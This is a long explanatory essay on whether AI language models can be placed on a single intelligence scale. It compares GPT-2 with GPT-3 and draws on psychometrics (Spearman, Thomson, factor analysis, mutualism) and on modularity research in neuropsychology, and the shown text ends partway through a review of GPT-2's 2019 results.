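# Is there one scale of general intelligence for AI systems? The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 as a test case

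## What it would mean to put AI systems on one intelligence scale

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Developers compare language models by giving them the same tests in reading, arithmetic, translation and other subjects, and a newer model often beats an older one on nearly all of them. People then tend to call the newer model more intelligent, as though intelligence were a single quantity like height. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025), a critique of this habit, finds that the idea of "more intelligent" models is central to how the field describes its progress, even though psychologists and neuroscientists have never agreed on what intelligence is.

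The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two language models from OpenAI, is a convenient case for examining the idea. GPT-3 beat GPT-2 on most of the tests that researchers gave to both. One underlying ability may have improved and raised all the scores, or many separate skills may have improved at the same time because the changes in training happened to benefit all of them. Both explanations fit the results. But if one ability is at work, a good score in one subject is evidence about subjects that nobody has tested, whereas it may not be if the skills are separate.

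### The two models and how researchers test them

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that the model has 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is the usual measure of a network's size. It was trained on text from 8 million web pages, only to predict the next word from all the previous ones. Such training compares the network's prediction with the actual next word, adjusts the parameters to make that word slightly more probable, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

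GPT-3 followed in May 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a model with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. The architecture is the same except for a change in the attention layers, which relate each word to earlier ones. The training text also grew, and now drew on a filtered crawl of the web, two collections of books and the English Wikipedia. So the model's size, the quantity and variety of its training text, and the length of its training all increased together.

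Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) argued in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper on GPT-2, that a network could learn to translate or answer questions by practising word prediction, because ordinary web pages contain accidental demonstrations of many tasks. For example, a news story might quote a politician in French and then give the English, and a network that predicts the English well is, in effect, translating. Radford and colleagues hoped such training would lead from "narrow experts", systems trained for one job on one dataset, to "competent generalists". But their reasoning leaves open what a generalist consists of, since each kind of demonstration could teach its own skill. Brown and colleagues use the plural when they write that training develops "a broad set of skills and pattern recognition abilities".

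A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. Before 2020, researchers usually prepared a model for a benchmark by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of that task, typically thousands or more. This changes the model's parameters. Brown and colleagues focused instead on few-shot prompting, which leaves the parameters unchanged. They put some solved examples in the model's input, usually between 10 and 100, followed by an unsolved one. They also ran one-shot tests, with a single example, and zero-shot tests, with only an instruction.

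These settings matter for any claim about general ability. A fine-tuned model's score partly measures the extra training, while a few-shot or zero-shot score is closer to what the model could already do. OpenAI tested GPT-2 mainly in the zero-shot setting, so comparing its scores with GPT-3's few-shot scores means comparing two test procedures as well as two models.

Brown and colleagues also averaged GPT-3's results over 42 benchmarks, but warned readers not to treat the average as a rigorous measure. Anyone can average benchmark results, so whether the average counts as a scale depends on what one claims about it.

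### Ranking, prediction and common cause

The phrase "one scale of intelligence" can mean at least three different claims. The ranking claim is that nearly all tests rank models in the same order. The prediction claim is that one number per model predicts most of its test scores. The common-cause claim is that one underlying ability produces the scores on different tests.

Some invented numbers show how the ranking claim can hold while the prediction claim fails. Suppose four models get these percentages of questions right:

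| Model | Reading | Arithmetic | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 60 | 4 | 12 |
| C | 62 | 6 | 50 |
| D | 64 | 80 | 52 |

The order is A, B, C, D on every test. Now a developer releases model E, which scores 63 in reading. If the ranking holds for E, it belongs between C and D, and its arithmetic score lies between 6 and 80, which is too wide a range to be a useful prediction. The large gains came between A and B in reading, between B and C in translation, and between C and D in arithmetic. One could draw a separate curve for each test through the scores of all four models, but four models give little reason to prefer one such curve to another.

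A single ability could still produce these scores if each test required a different minimum of it. So the common-cause claim could be true even if the prediction claim (at least in its simple, straight-line form) is false.

It is also easy to construct a case in which performance on one skill predicts performance on another without a common cause. A developer's models might have three unrelated skills, each of which improves only with training text of its own kind. The developer buys equal amounts of all three kinds of text for models P to S, but buys only extra arithmetic text for model T.

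| Model | Reading text (units) | Arithmetic text (units) | Translation text (units) | Reading score | Arithmetic score | Translation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 1 | 42 | 15 | 15 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 2 | 54 | 30 | 25 |
| R | 3 | 3 | 3 | 66 | 45 | 35 |
| S | 4 | 4 | 4 | 78 | 60 | 45 |
| T | 1 | 4 | 1 | 42 | 60 | 15 |

Among P, Q, R and S, a model's reading score exactly predicts its arithmetic and translation scores. A researcher who saw only those scores might well conclude that a single ability was growing, but the skills share only the developer's purchasing policy. Model T shows this, because its arithmetic score matches S's while its reading and translation scores are the same as P's. GPT-3 resembles S more than T, because OpenAI increased everything at once.

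### Correlations, components and factors

The usual tools for studying these claims come from the psychology of human testing, where Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that a general factor lies behind the correlations among people's test scores. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applies the same statistics to language models, treating models as the test-takers and tasks as the test items. It describes the analogy as "mathematical (rather than cognitive)", a sensible caution because the statistics can be applied to language models whether or not the psychological theory holds for them.

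A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It is 1 when a rising line fits perfectly and 0 when there is no linear relation. Across models P to S, every pair of tests correlates at 1. Across models A to D, the correlations are 0.43 for reading and arithmetic, 0.66 for reading and translation, and 0.64 for arithmetic and translation, even though the models rank in the same order on every test. Psychologists call it a positive manifold when all the tests in a set correlate positively with one another.

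Principal component analysis compresses such a table. The analyst first standardises each test's scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Each test then has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, so k tests have a total variance of k. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the standardised scores that has the greatest possible variance when the squared weights add up to 1. Its variance divided by k is the share of "variance explained". Each later component is chosen in the same way, but must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

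In its simplest form, factor analysis assumes that each standardised test score equals a loading times an unobserved factor, plus a remainder specific to that test. With a single factor, the loading is the correlation between the test and the factor, and its square is the share of the test's variance that the factor explains. If a benchmark has a loading of 0.9, the factor explains 81% of its variance and the remainder accounts for the other 19%. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the same vocabulary to language models, using "loads" to mean that the fitted coefficient between a factor and a benchmark is significantly positive.

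*Exploratory Factor Analysis*, a textbook chapter from the University of Toronto, warns that people often confuse principal component analysis with factor analysis. Components are sums of the observed data, so they exist for any table of scores, whereas factors are unobserved, and believing in them requires accepting a statistical model that may fit badly. *AI Cartography* (2026) sets out two extreme models for benchmark scores. In one, every benchmark measures its own ability and the abilities are uncorrelated, so scores on different benchmarks should not correlate. In the other, a single general factor accounts for everything the benchmarks share, so removing it should leave no correlation between them. Models between these extremes have several factors, including group factors, which affect only some of the tests, such as reasoning tests.

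When there are two or more factors, infinitely many sets of factors reproduce the same correlations equally well, as the Toronto chapter explains. The analyst picks the set that is easiest to interpret, so a factor named "reasoning" is partly a product of that choice.

### How much the first component explains

For one special case the share of the first component has an exact formula. If k tests all correlate with one another at the same positive value r, the share is

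(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

Because the tests are interchangeable, the best weighted sum gives each of them the same weight, 1/√k. The variance of that sum is the total of all entries in the correlation table, divided by k. The table has k ones on its diagonal and k(k − 1) entries equal to r, so the variance is 1 + (k − 1)r. Dividing this by the tests' total variance, k, gives the share. *A Geometric Perspective on the Power of Principal Component Association Tests* (2017) states the same result and adds that every other component has a variance of 1 − r.

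If every pair of five tests correlates at 0.8, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + 4 × 0.8)/5, or 84%, and the other four components have 4% each. If the correlations are 0.2, the first component's share is 36%, only 16 points above the 20% that five uncorrelated tests would give.

The number of tests also matters. With 50 tests and r = 0.2, the share falls to 21.6%, yet the first component is more than thirteen times as large as any other. *Collective Origin of the Coexistence of Apparent RMT Noise* notes that, in general, even a weak shared correlation produces a very large leading component when there are enough variables. As tests are added, the share falls towards r. The percentage of variance that one component explains therefore means little without the number of tests and their typical correlation, and when all the correlations are equal, those two numbers determine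 it. A high percentage also doesn't guarantee useful predictions. The first component explains 72% of the variance in the scores of models A to D, yet given those scores, E's arithmetic score could be anywhere between 6 and 80.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi takes the point much further in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), an essay on human intelligence testing. He observes that if all the correlations between tests are positive, algebra alone guarantees a leading factor on which every test loads positively. To see how large that factor would typically be, he had a computer generate random positive correlations among five imaginary tests a thousand times. On average, a single factor described 47% of the variance.

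Shalizi then simulated 2,766 abilities that were completely independent of one another. The score on each of 11 imaginary tests was the sum of several hundred abilities, and some abilities counted towards more than one test. A single factor described 48% of the variance in the scores of 1,000 imaginary people, and one factor was sufficient by a standard statistical check. Shalizi notes that this run was on the high side; the average over a thousand repetitions was 29%. The tests correlated because they drew on overlapping sets of abilities. Correlations of this kind, however strong, are therefore poor evidence for a common cause, although the simulation does not refute one and Shalizi does not claim that it does.

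### What evidence could separate one ability from many skills

GPT-2 and GPT-3 alone cannot show whether AI systems fit on one intelligence scale, because a straight line passes through any two points. Across two models, every pair of tests on which GPT-3 did better has a correlation of exactly 1. More models help only if they differ in more than size. Radford and colleagues trained four sizes of model. Brown and colleagues trained eight, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Within such a family, any two skills that improve with size will correlate, much as shoe size and vocabulary do among schoolchildren of different ages. A better sample would include models of similar size from different developers, with different training text and methods, so that a model could be strong in one skill and weak in an unrelated one.

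Training experiments can go further because they change one thing on purpose, as the imaginary developer did with model T. Researchers can train one copy of a model on mathematics and another on an equal amount of unrelated material, then compare the two on reading, writing and logic. An improvement in one skill caused by training in another is called transfer. If the copy trained on mathematics improved only at mathematics, that would be strong evidence against a single ability. Broad transfer would suggest that the skills share something, although it might be something modest, such as a habit of answering in the format that the tests require.

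Researchers can also disable parts of a network and record which test scores fall, much as neuropsychologists study patients with damage to particular areas of the brain. Shalizi points out that such patients revealed many specific links among human abilities that factor analysis had never suggested. If disabling one part of a language model ruined only its arithmetic, that part would be a good candidate for a module, a component that does one kind of task. If every score fell, the part would be doing something that all the tests require. Showing that this was intelligence would take more work, because damage to the parts that process the question would also lower every score.

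## The general factor and the modular mind in human psychology, 1904 to 2019

Psychologists have studied the structure of human ability mainly by analysing correlations between many people's scores on many tests, and by examining what individual people can still do after brain damage. For more than a century, they have found a general factor in the correlations. But after brain damage, one ability can fail while others survive almost intact. These findings seem contradictory only if a general factor has to be a part of the mind.

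### Spearman's common function

Charles Spearman's *General Intelligence* (1904) describes tests of schoolchildren. At one preparatory school, Spearman took the boys' examination ranks in four subjects, adjusted them for age, and added their rank in music and their ability to tell apart two tones of nearly the same pitch. Every pair of measures correlated positively:

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
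|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |

The correlations shrink, almost without exception, as one reads to the right or down. Spearman called this pattern a hierarchy, and a single factor would explain it. If two tests have nothing in common except one factor, their correlation is the product of their loadings. For any four tests, it follows that certain products of correlations must be equal, for example:

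r(classics, mathematics) × r(French, pitch) = r(classics, pitch) × r(French, mathematics)

With Spearman's figures, the left side is 0.70 × 0.65 = 0.455 and the right side is 0.66 × 0.67 = 0.442, so the two are close. He later used the differences between such products, called tetrad differences, to test for a general factor.

Spearman also corrected for measurement error, which makes two measures of the same ability agree only partly and weakens their correlations with other measures. He divided the average correlation between two groups of tests by the square root of the product of the average correlations within each group. A result of 1 means that what the tests in one group have in common is also what the tests in the other have in common. When Spearman compared music and pitch with the four school subjects, one version of the calculation gave 1.04, which is impossible for a correlation,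 and another gave 0.96. He averaged them to 1.00. The sample was small, at 22 boys.

Closely related subjects gave a different result. Two Latin studies (translation and grammar) correlated at 0.66, two French ones (prose and dictation) at 0.71, and the Latin studies correlated with the French ones at 0.59 on average. The correction gives 0.59/√(0.66 × 0.71) = 0.86, or 74% when squared, so about a quarter of what the Latin studies had in common was unrelated to French. However, Spearman concluded that the correlations between dissimilar activities came from "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The words in brackets allow for more than one cause.

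### Separate abilities and Carroll's hierarchy

Spearman's first model had one general factor plus a remainder specific to each test. Other psychologists soon found that the remainders were not entirely specific. Vocabulary and reading comprehension, for instance, correlate more strongly with each other than with mental rotation, the ability to imagine an object turned round. In 1938 Louis Thurstone proposed instead that people have several uncorrelated "primary mental abilities", such as verbal comprehension, number and spatial ability. *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) recounts that these abilities turned out to correlate with one another, and that psychologists put a general factor above them to account for it.

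John Carroll gave the compromise its best-known form in 1993, after reanalysing more than 460 sets of test data. His hierarchy has many narrow abilities at the bottom, eight broad ones in the middle, including reasoning, memory and processing speed, and a general factor, which psychologists write as *g*, at the top. Most researchers now accept some version of it as a description of the scores. But Kovacs and Conway point out that the top level is optional, because an analyst can let the broad abilities correlate and stop there. The hierarchical model is a restricted version of that model, so it can never fit the correlations better.

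The share of variance that the general factor explains depends on the tests and the people taking them. Kovacs and Conway cite estimates of 40% and 50% for diverse tests in large samples, while de la Fuente, Davies and colleagues (2021), in *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits*, put the range at 25% to 50%. In their data, from seven short tests in the UK Biobank health study, the average correlation was only 0.232, and the first principal component explained 35.8% of the variance. If every correlation equaled that average, the component would explain (1 + 6 × 0.232)/7, or 34.2%, so the average correlation and the number of tests account for nearly all of the 35.8%. A factor model gave 26.5%, because it separates the variance specific to single tests from the general factor.

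*Just one g* (Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues, 2004) tested whether the general factor depends on who designs the tests. The participants were 436 adults, mostly twins who had grown up apart and members of their families. They took 42 tests from three batteries developed by different groups. One battery emphasised inductive reasoning and verbal knowledge, another emphasised nonverbal reasoning and the visualisation of patterns, and the third was the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard IQ test. The researchers extracted a general factor from each battery separately, and the correlations between the three factors were 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

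That is strong evidence that a broad battery measures the same general factor whoever writes it. The loadings of single tests on this factor ranged from 0.31, for tracing a path through a grid of dots, to 0.85, for working out relationships in a family tree. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the general factor accounts for perhaps half of the variability in mental ability. They warn against treating the rest as noise, because different batteries also measure the other abilities consistently.

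### A general factor from independent elements

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson anticipated Shalizi's point about overlapping abilities by some ninety years. His argument is easiest to follow with a small invented case. Suppose the mind contains six elements, which vary independently from person to person and have equal variance. A person's score on each of four tests is the sum of three elements:

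| Test | Elements it uses |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1, 2, 3 |
| Arithmetic | 1, 4, 5 |
| Rotation | 2, 4, 6 |
| Music | 3, 5, 6 |

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, shows that the correlation between two such sums is the number of elements they share divided by the square root of the product of the number of elements in each. Vocabulary and arithmetic share only element 1, so their correlation is 1/√(3 × 3), or one third. Every other pair also shares exactly one element, so all the correlations are one third.

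A single-factor model fits this table perfectly, even though no element affects more than two of the four tests. If each test has a loading of √(1/3), about 0.58, the product of any two loadings is one third, which equals every correlation in the table. All the tetrad differences are therefore zero. The first principal component accounts for (1 + 3 × 1/3)/4 = 50% of the variance, three times as much as any other component.

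Thomson's own demonstration was larger and used 145 dice. He defined ten "tests", each the sum of some of the dice; 109 of the dice counted towards one test each and 36 towards several, but never more than five. He and his students threw all the dice 36 times to imitate a class of 36 boys, and the resulting scores passed Spearman's criterion for a general factor. Thomson concluded that Spearman's calculations could not be used to distinguish a general factor from overlapping group factors, but he warned readers not to infer that general ability is a fiction.

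Spearman complained that the dice had been arranged to give the desired result, and Thomson agreed that the arrangement was not random. In later work, Thomson had each test draw at random from a pool of small elements, which he called bonds. If there are 1,000 bonds and each test draws on its own random half, two tests will share about 250. Their correlation is then 250/√(500 × 500), or 0.5, and with ten tests the first component accounts for 55% of the variance. If two tests draw on different fractions of the pool, p₁ and p₂, their expected correlation is √(p₁p₂). The tetrad differences then vanish, because each is the difference between two products of correlations that contain the same four fractions.

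The random version also reproduces Johnson and colleagues' finding, because two tests from different batteries overlap, on average, exactly as much as two tests from the same battery. Applying Spearman's correction to the batteries therefore gives 0.5/√(0.5 × 0.5) = 1. Agreement between batteries shows that the general factor is a stable property of human test scores, but it can't show whether one ability or a thousand bonds produces it.

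Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, objects that Thomson assumed what he claimed to explain. In the random version, any bond can contribute to any test, which makes every bond a small piece of general ability. Tredoux also asks how a mind would bring the right bonds to a problem and combine their partial results, since hard problems often consist of steps that depend on each other. The first objection works against the random version, but it does not apply to the six-element example or the dice of 1916, where each element helps with no more than half the tests. But those arrangements are special, so the hierarchy they produce is hard to attribute to chance, and someone would have to explain why human abilities overlap in just that way.

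### Abilities that help one another grow

In 2006, Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam proposed a different explanation. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* compares the mind to a lake. Ecologists might find that lakes with cleaner water also have more fish and more kinds of plants, and a factor analysis would yield a general factor of lake quality. They wouldn't need to look for a single underlying cause, because the water, fish and plants affect one another. Similarly, a child with better short-term memory can develop better thinking strategies, which in turn use memory more efficiently. Van der Maas and colleagues call this mutualism.

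Their model gives each person a set of abilities x₁, x₂ and so on, which grow according to

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

where the sum runs over all the other abilities j. The first term describes ordinary limited growth: ability i grows at a rate aᵢ and would level off at its own limit Kᵢ, which might reflect the size or speed of the brain tissue involved. The second term adds the help from other abilities, and Mᵢⱼ is the strength of the help that ability j gives to ability i. Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero, which happens when

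xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Each ability thus ends at its own limit plus a contribution from all the others. If language and memory help each other with a strength of 0.5, a person whose limits are both 4 ends with a score of 8 in each. A second person, with a language limit of 10 and the same memory limit, ends with 16 in language and 12 in memory. The second person has a better memory only because their language limit is higher. If the two limits vary independently and equally across a population, the final abilities correlate at 0.8.

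Van der Maas and colleagues ran the model for 1,000 simulated people with 16 abilities each and drew all the limits independently. Without links between abilities, the final scores were uncorrelated. When each ability helped every other with a strength of just 0.05, the correlations rose to about 0.5 and a single factor fitted the scores well. The result held when about 5% of the links were harmful. When the researchers made the links strong within four groups of abilities and weak between them, the scores had four group factors under a general factor, much like Carroll's hierarchy.

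Under mutualism, two people can have the same high general score for different reasons, one because the upper limit on their memory is exceptionally high and the other because the limit on their language is. That fits the long failure to find a single biological quantity behind the general factor. Kovacs and Conway note that even a promising candidate, the integrity of the brain's white matter, explains only about 10% of the variance in the general factor. Mutualism also explains why test scores in the first three years of life hardly predict scores at 18, since abilities in the model start out uncorrelated and become linked as they grow. Most of this evidence is indirect, and an experiment on transfer would be a more direct test.

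### Overlapping executive processes

Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory brings Thomson's idea closer to what psychologists know about the mind by replacing his unspecified bonds with two kinds of processes. Executive processes hold a goal in mind, direct attention and suppress distractions, and many different tests require them. Other processes are specific to one kind of material, such as words or shapes.

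Suppose every test uses ten processes, and any two tests share four executive processes. Two verbal tests also share three verbal processes, so by Thomson's formula they correlate at 7/10. A verbal test and a spatial test share only the executive processes, so they correlate at 4/10. Burgoyne (2022) explains that the shared general processes produce the positive correlations, and the shared specific processes make similar tests cluster. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, stress that the theory has several executive processes and no single general ability.

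This changes the meaning of an IQ score. Kovacs and Conway (2019) argue that IQ summarises specific abilities, much as a cost-of-living index summarises many prices without causing any of them. Such a score may be very useful, but it does not measure an underlying general ability in the way a thermometer measures a temperature that already exists and causes the reading. A sceptic might answer that processes which nearly every test requires are already most of what people mean by general intelligence. The disagreement is then partly about whether several such processes should be given a single name.

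Genetic data have not settled the matter either. De la Fuente and colleagues found that a general genetic factor accounted for an average of 58.4% of the genetic variance in their seven tests. The figure was 95% for a test that involves switching between sequences, but only 9% for reaction time. Many genetic influences on ability are therefore widely shared. But a gene that affected one of Thomson's elements would influence every test that used it, and under mutualism a gene that raised the limit of one ability would also raise the others. According to work that Kovacs and Conway cite, no statistical method can use test correlations to distinguish sampling models from a general ability. Researchers therefore need other evidence, and an obvious source is the study of abilities within a single person.

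### Modules and their critics

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that parts of the mind work as separate devices, or modules. He listed nine typical features. A module deals with one kind of input, operates automatically and fast, and gives the rest of the mind access only to its results, which are fairly simple. It has a fixed location in the brain, breaks down in characteristic ways, and develops in a regular order in children. Fodor considered the most important feature to be encapsulation, which means that a module cannot use knowledge from elsewhere in the mind. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has measured them.

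Fodor regarded perception and language processing as modular, but not the central systems that form beliefs and make plans, because almost any fact might be relevant to a belief. For example, a detective may need to know about tides, train times and jealousy to solve one murder. In his account, the mind therefore has both specialised parts and something general.

Leda Cosmides, John Tooby, Dan Sperber and others went further and proposed massive modularity, the view that the mind consists largely or entirely of modules. Their main argument is that our ancestors faced particular problems, such as finding food and choosing allies, and evolution favoured specialised mechanisms because each could solve its own problem faster than a general learner that has to consider every possibility. Cosmides supported the view with a reasoning puzzle in which people decide which of four cards to turn over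 to check a rule. Most people fail when the rule is about letters and numbers, but do much better when breaking the rule means taking a benefit without meeting the requirement for it. She inferred that humans have a special mechanism for detecting cheats.

Critics attacked both the experiment and the general argument. In 1995 Sperber himself, with Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto, found that people could also solve versions of the puzzle that didn't involve cheating, if the wording made the right cards seem relevant. Fodor replied to the general argument in 2000. He argued that if every module handles only one kind of problem, something has to recognise the kind of problem and pass it to the right module, and that device must deal with more than one kind. Jesse Prinz later questioned whether even perception is encapsulated, since expectations and context can influence what people perceive.

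Some defenders, notably Peter Carruthers, responded by weakening the definition of a module to a part with its own function that can change or fail separately, whether or not it is encapsulated. This makes massive modularity easier to defend but less surprising, because most complicated biological systems have such parts. The weaker definition is still the one that matters for comparing skills, because it lets us predict what should happen when a part is damaged.

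### Evidence from patients and brain scans

Suppose a patient can no longer do arithmetic but still speaks normally. Arithmetic might depend on a separate part of the brain, or it might be harder than speaking, so that general damage would affect it first. The second explanation becomes much less plausible if another patient can still do arithmetic but no longer speaks normally. Neuropsychologists call such a pair of cases a double dissociation.

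In 2005, Rosemary Varley and colleagues reported one half of such a pair in three men with extensive damage to the left side of the brain and a severe loss of grammar. The men had trouble with sentences in which word order determines who did what to whom, such as "the boy chased the girl". But they could solve subtraction problems, where order also matters (59 − 13 and 13 − 59 have different answers), and expressions with brackets, where one structure sits inside another. So adults can calculate without an intact grammar, although the cases do not show that a child could learn arithmetic without language.

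The other half comes from patients such as a woman whom Lisa Cipolotti, Brian Butterworth and Gianfranco Denes described in 1991. She could barely deal with any number above four, while her language remained largely intact. Kovacs and Conway cite further double dissociations between verbal and spatial abilities, after brain damage and in developmental disorders. They consider this strong evidence that people do not use the same general ability for tests with different content.

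Double dissociations are limited evidence for modules. In 1995 David Plaut damaged a simulated neural network that had learned to connect written words with their meanings. Some lesions mainly impaired the reading of concrete words and others mainly that of abstract words, although the network had no separate module for either. Evidence from healthy brains is therefore valuable, because it does not depend on the effects of damage.

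In 2011, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues used functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, to test whether the brain's language areas also respond to other tasks. These areas lie in slightly different places in different people, so averaging many brains can blur them into their neighbours. The researchers therefore first located the areas in each participant that responded more to sentences than to lists of invented words. They then tested the same areas, which neuroscientists call the language network, on arithmetic, working memory, cognitive control and music, and found little or no response.

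Other regions in the frontal and parietal lobes do the reverse. John Duncan named them the multiple-demand network because they become active in many kinds of demanding tasks. Fedorenko, Duncan and Nancy Kanwisher showed in 2013 that the same small regions responded more to the harder versions of tasks as different as arithmetic, remembering locations and ignoring misleading information. Some of these regions lie right beside language areas. In 2018, Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan, Fedorenko and Facundo Manes found that among 80 patients with brain damage, the amount of damage to the multiple-demand network predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, while damage to the language network did not.

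These results count against simple versions of both positions. Language has its own machinery, which would be odd if one general ability handled every task. But Kovacs and Conway go too far when they write that there seems to be "simply no place in the brain for general intelligence". The multiple-demand network is at least a candidate for part of it, and it fits their own theory rather well, since one would expect such a network to perform executive processes. The network is general in the sense that many tasks use it, but each of those tasks also uses other parts of the brain.

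### Why both findings can be true

The general factor describes differences between people, whereas a module is part of how one person's mind is organised. Kovacs and Conway imagine a man called John who does better than most people on a vocabulary test. Correlations between tests suggest that he will probably do better than most in mental rotation too, but they don't show that he used the same general ability on both tests. Kovacs and Conway add that the last survivor of a meteor strike would still have cognitive abilities but no general factor, because there would be nobody to differ from.

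Both findings can hold at once in the six-element mind. A single general factor perfectly fits the population's scores on all four tests. Suppose an injury destroys element 2 in one person, which impairs vocabulary and rotation but not arithmetic or music. Another person loses element 4, which impairs arithmetic and rotation but not vocabulary or music. Together, these two patients form a double dissociation between vocabulary and arithmetic.

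The example also bears on an old objection to Thomson's sampling theory. Van der Maas and colleagues report that critics thought the theory had to predict general impairment after brain damage, whereas real impairments are sometimes very specific. The theory predicts general impairment if each test draws on a large random share of the brain, but not if each element serves only a few tests.

Modules can even exist alongside a real common cause. Arthur Jensen, one of the best-known defenders of the general factor, denied that it is a mental process. According to Kovacs and Conway, he saw it as something that affects all the specific abilities, such as the speed of mental operations. Similarly, one lamp in a house can break without the others, but a drop in the mains voltage dims them all. Double dissociations are therefore evidence against a single component used in every test, but not against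 a shared condition that affects how well separate components work.

Correlations between people's abilities may also fail to hold for changes over time. Skilled typists tend to be both faster and more accurate than beginners, but any one typist will make more mistakes by speeding up. Similarly, scores on abstract puzzles and vocabulary rise together among people tested at the same time, but they rose at very different rates over the twentieth century. Kovacs and Conway report that scores on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of abstract puzzles, rose by as much as 15 IQ points per generation, while vocabulary and mental arithmetic gained only 2 or 3 points in half a century. A general factor estimated within one generation would have poorly predicted what the next generation would do better.

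### Applying the distinction to other minds

The human mind has separable parts, and its test scores also show a general factor, so finding one of these in a different kind of mind is not evidence against the other. If researchers find a general factor across many language models, they learn how the models differ, but they still have to look inside a model to see what it uses for each task. Likewise, finding a part of a network that does only arithmetic would not rule out a strong general factor across models.

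Loadings measured in people do not apply to language models, because a loading depends on the population taking the test as well as on the test itself. In the data of Johnson and colleagues, repeating strings of digits had a loading of 0.52. People find this task difficult because they can hold only a few digits in mind, but a language model receives the whole string in its input and can refer back to it. The same test may therefore measure something quite different in a model, or hardly anything.

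The populations differ as well. Spearman adjusted the boys' examination ranks for age, and Johnson and colleagues removed the effects of age and sex before their analysis. For language models, the nearest equivalent of age is size, and differences in size alone can make skills correlate within a family such as GPT-3's. Whether to remove the effect of size depends on whether one regards it as a nuisance, like a child's age, or as a cause of the ability being measured.

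The case for human modules is no easier to transfer to language models. It rests partly on evolution and partly on brain anatomy, and a language model shares neither with us. The patients studied by Varley and colleagues show that grammar and arithmetic can be separate in a human mind. But a language model learns arithmetic largely from the same text as grammar, through the same adjustments to the same parameters, and only experiments on the model itself can establish whether the two skills are separate.

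## What improved between GPT-2 and GPT-3, task by task

OpenAI's papers on GPT-2 and GPT-3 report results on dozens of tests, and GPT-3 did better on every test scored in both. The gains were very unequal. GPT-3 answered sums that smaller versions of it almost always got wrong, but on a few tasks it did little better than guessing. If a single ability produced the improvement, it has to explain why the gains varied so much as well as why all the shared scores improved.

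### What changed and what stayed the same

Brown and colleagues kept GPT-2's training task and its way of dividing text into tokens. They also kept its design, except for the attention layers, but made nearly everything bigger.

| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Layers | 48 | 96 |
| Longest input (tokens) | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Training text available | 40 gigabytes | 499 billion tokens |
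| Tokens processed in training | not stated | 300 billion |

The kind of training text also changed. For GPT-2, Radford and colleagues collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had rated well. They avoided Common Crawl, a huge public archive of the web, because much of it was unintelligible, and they removed Wikipedia and pages in languages other than English. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues used Common Crawl, but trained a classifier to pick out pages that resembled carefully chosen text. Filtering and removing duplicates reduced the archive from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. They also used the better sources more often, so GPT-3 was trained on Wikipedia 3.4 times over on average, but on less than half of the filtered Common Crawl. About 7% of the words in GPT-3's training data were in languages other than English.

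One can estimate the computation used to train a model from its size and the number of training tokens. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and training roughly triples that to six. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so it needed about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion operations, or 3 × 10²³. A version with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on the same number of tokens, needed about 130 times less computation.

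### What GPT-2 could do in 2019

Radford and colleagues first tested how well GPT-2 predicts the next word in a text. This is usually measured by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability that a model assigns to each actual next word. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. GPT-2 beat the best published results on seven of eight text collections without being trained on any of them. It did badly on the eighth, where the sentences are in random order, so earlier sentences don't help predict later ones.

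Results on more specific tasks were uneven. CoQA tests reading comprehension by having a model answer a series of questions about a passage. Its F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. GPT-2 scored 55, while people score about 89. GPT-2 matched or beat three of four earlier systems without training on the more than 127,000 CoQA questions and answers those systems had used. However, it often used simple shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with any name from the passage.

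GPT-2 was much worse at summarising the news. Radford and colleagues prompted it by adding "TL;DR:" (internet slang for "too long; didn't read") to the end of an article, then scored the result by the words and phrases it shared with a human summary. GPT-2 averaged 21.4, hardly better than three sentences taken at random from the article (21.0) and well below its first three sentences (31.6). Without the "TL;DR:", GPT-2's score fell to 15.0, so the prompt did help.

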